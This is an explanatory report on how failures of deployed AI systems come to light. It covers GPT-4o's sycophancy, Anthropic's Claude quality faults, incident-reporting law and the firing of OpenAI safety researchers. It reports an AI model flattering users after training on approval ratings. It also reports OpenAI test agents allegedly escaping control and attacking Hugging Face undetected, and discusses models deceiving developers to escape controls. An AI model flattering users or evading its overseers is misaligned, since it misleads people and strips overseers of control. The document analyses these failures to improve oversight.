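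Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. A small group of ordinary users tried it and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what the company called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

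The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures. It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

Users' feedback had probably helped to cause the problem as well as to hide it. OpenAI had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. If 12% of people who get an agreeable answer press thumbs-up, compared with 10% of those who get a frank one, training on those ratings will make the model more agreeable, even when frankness would help people more. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

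This is a reason to be cautious about the thumbs-down button that Joyce and colleagues suggest for hospitals. A clinician might approve a fluent note without noticing that it leaves out an allergy. A developer that trained its model on such approvals could reward the omissions it was trying to prevent. Using the button to flag individual cases for someone to investigate is safer.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. By Sunday 27 April, early usage, users' feedback and other signals had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected and used feedback.

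In its longer account, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the figures looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations when it announced an update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets the episode as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. It quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback.

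A promise to take testers' doubts seriously is hard to apply because testers may also doubt updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI would have to record the doubts before every launch and check later how often they were right, as in Meehl's test of clinicians' exceptions. If testers doubted ten updates and only one was bad, blocking all ten would hold back nine harmless updates, but a few extra days of testing for each might be worthwhile.

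### Claude's faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that ran the models, which InfoQ (2025) describes. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another began on 25 August and corrupted some output from three models. The third, in the software that prepared the model to run on certain chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

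The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first link them to a recent change in how it distributed requests. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and taken steps to address each. It closed the incident five days later.

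Anthropic's tests had missed the decline that users noticed, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*. A test that scores only the final answer misses mistakes that the model corrects along the way. Call-centre figures similarly miss the AI's mistakes when a worker corrects them before they affect the customer.

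Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing some exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Afterwards, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, more testing of the systems customers were using, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

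This problem would be harder for a hospital, because the conversation may contain a patient's medical details. The clinician could replace those details with invented ones, check that the failure still happens and send the developer the altered conversation. If the failure disappears, perhaps because it depended on an unusual drug name, the hospital would need an agreement that lets a few people at the vendor or developer examine the original.

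### Claude Code in 2026

A few months later, users again noticed faults that Anthropic's tests had not. This time the complaints concerned Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes it made in March and April 2026:

| Change | Effect | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
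| Claude did less reasoning by default | Users said it seemed less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | It became forgetful and repeated itself | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | Its code got worse | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had made the first change deliberately, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the change made answers only slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter. The company told users about the new setting and made it easier to change, but most left it alone. It reversed the change after more users complained.

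The second change contained a bug. Claude was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so again at every later turn. It therefore kept working without remembering why it had made earlier choices. The bug got through reviews by people and software, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

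Several weeks of testing had shown no decline from the third change. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but it could not easily distinguish the first complaints from normal variation. It writes that the people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

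Fortune (2026) gives a less favourable account, reporting that the decline, the slow response to complaints and what users saw as hidden price rises were testing programmers' loyalty to the product. Anthropic maintained that it had been open with users and pointed to the technical causes it had published.

In both the 2025 and 2026 episodes, users noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests had missed. The company's accounts are credible on this point, since it had little to gain from admitting it. They are less useful for judging whether it acted quickly enough, because they cover only complaints that led to a correction. The two episodes also had different causes, so the second does not prove that Anthropic ignored the lessons of the first.

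Claude Code's users also had advantages that most frontline workers lack. Programmers know how to describe a software fault, can often run the same task again, and complained in public where potential customers could see. A nurse can't repeat a consultation to check whether the AI leaves out the patient's allergy again. Hospital staff may also have to keep the details confidential, and the hospital, not the nurse, decides whether to cancel the contract.

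### Bad answers and unsafe behaviour

Anthropic was dealing with complaints from paying customers that a product had become less useful. A developer has a commercial reason to listen to such complaints, and it can often fix the fault by restoring an earlier setting. Reports of unsafe behaviour are different because the person at risk may not be the customer, the behaviour may be rare, and the developer might have to stop a valuable model instead of adjusting it.

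Workers can't always tell which kind of problem they have found. A sentence missing from an AI-written note may look like a quality problem, but it is a safety problem if the sentence was about an allergy. OpenAI's testers were worried about tone, but the behaviour raised concerns about users' mental health. A developer that sent every complaint about tone to a product team could miss a hazard. It would do better to consider what could happen if the same failure affected a different user, whatever category the reporter chose.

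The clearest recent example of an outside warning about unsafe AI behaviour came from the target of an attack, not from a workplace that used the product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

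The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that the agents had escaped, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. But if OpenAI's account of how it found out is correct, its own monitoring did not alert it, and its first effective warning came from the victim.

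Hugging Face was unusually well placed to give that warning because it could detect a break-in, identify where it came from, and contact the developer directly. A benefits office might notice that an AI agent had changed several claimants' records but be unable to show which company's model was responsible.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to report some problems to developers. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it and, where relevant, inform the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious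 incident, it must immediately tell the provider first.

Article 73 then requires the provider to report the incident to a national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A *serious incident* directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI in medical devices, providers report most of these incidents under the existing rules for those devices instead.

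A near miss is not a serious incident under this definition. If Adam Hart had worked in Europe, his refusal to give the fluids would not by itself have led to a report under Article 73, although his hospital might have had to tell the provider about the alert during ordinary monitoring. Many tools in this area are not high-risk under the Act. A call-centre assistant that splits phone numbers would normally fall outside these duties.

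Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This could help staff connect a failure with AI, but the duty covers workers who will be *subject to* the system, such as those whose shifts or performance ratings it affects. The duty does not clearly cover a nurse who receives an alert about a patient.

Article 26 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, in December 2026 a European hospital would have no duty under Article 26 to tell a vendor about a dangerous alert.

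Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The duty applies whichever product a worker uses the model through, but developers can report only the incidents they know about, so it depends on vendors and deployers telling them about failures.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. As passed, it requires developers of *frontier models* to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these models by the very large amount of computing used to train them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report such incidents to the office,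 so a frontline worker would not need an employer's permission to do so.

Few failures at work would qualify, however. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An allergy left out of one patient's note would not count, and an agent's escape from a test might not either if nobody was hurt.

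### When the warning comes from the developer's staff

Safety researchers at AI developers face a difficulty related to that of frontline workers. They may know about a hazard before anyone outside does, but the people they would have to persuade also control their jobs. SB 53 protects some of them by barring developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Some Finnish health workers had complained about a lack of such feedback.

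The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators. That omission became relevant in October 2026, when it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disagreed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that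 talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the employees accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. They also feared that it might abandon a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied.

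Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR while company policy limited what he could share. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect sensitive information, including details that would help someone attack its systems. But it did not say publicly what the three had disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether the breach was serious or the dismissal fair.

The researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could be true even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Someone deciding whether to speak to an evaluator has to guess what will happen, and three dismissals with no detailed public explanation make that harder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of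 Representatives later asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

Clearer rules could reduce the risk for both sides. A developer could agree with an evaluator in advance on which records staff may share, and could name someone outside the chain of command to settle doubtful cases quickly. Pilots have similar certainty when they report to NASA.
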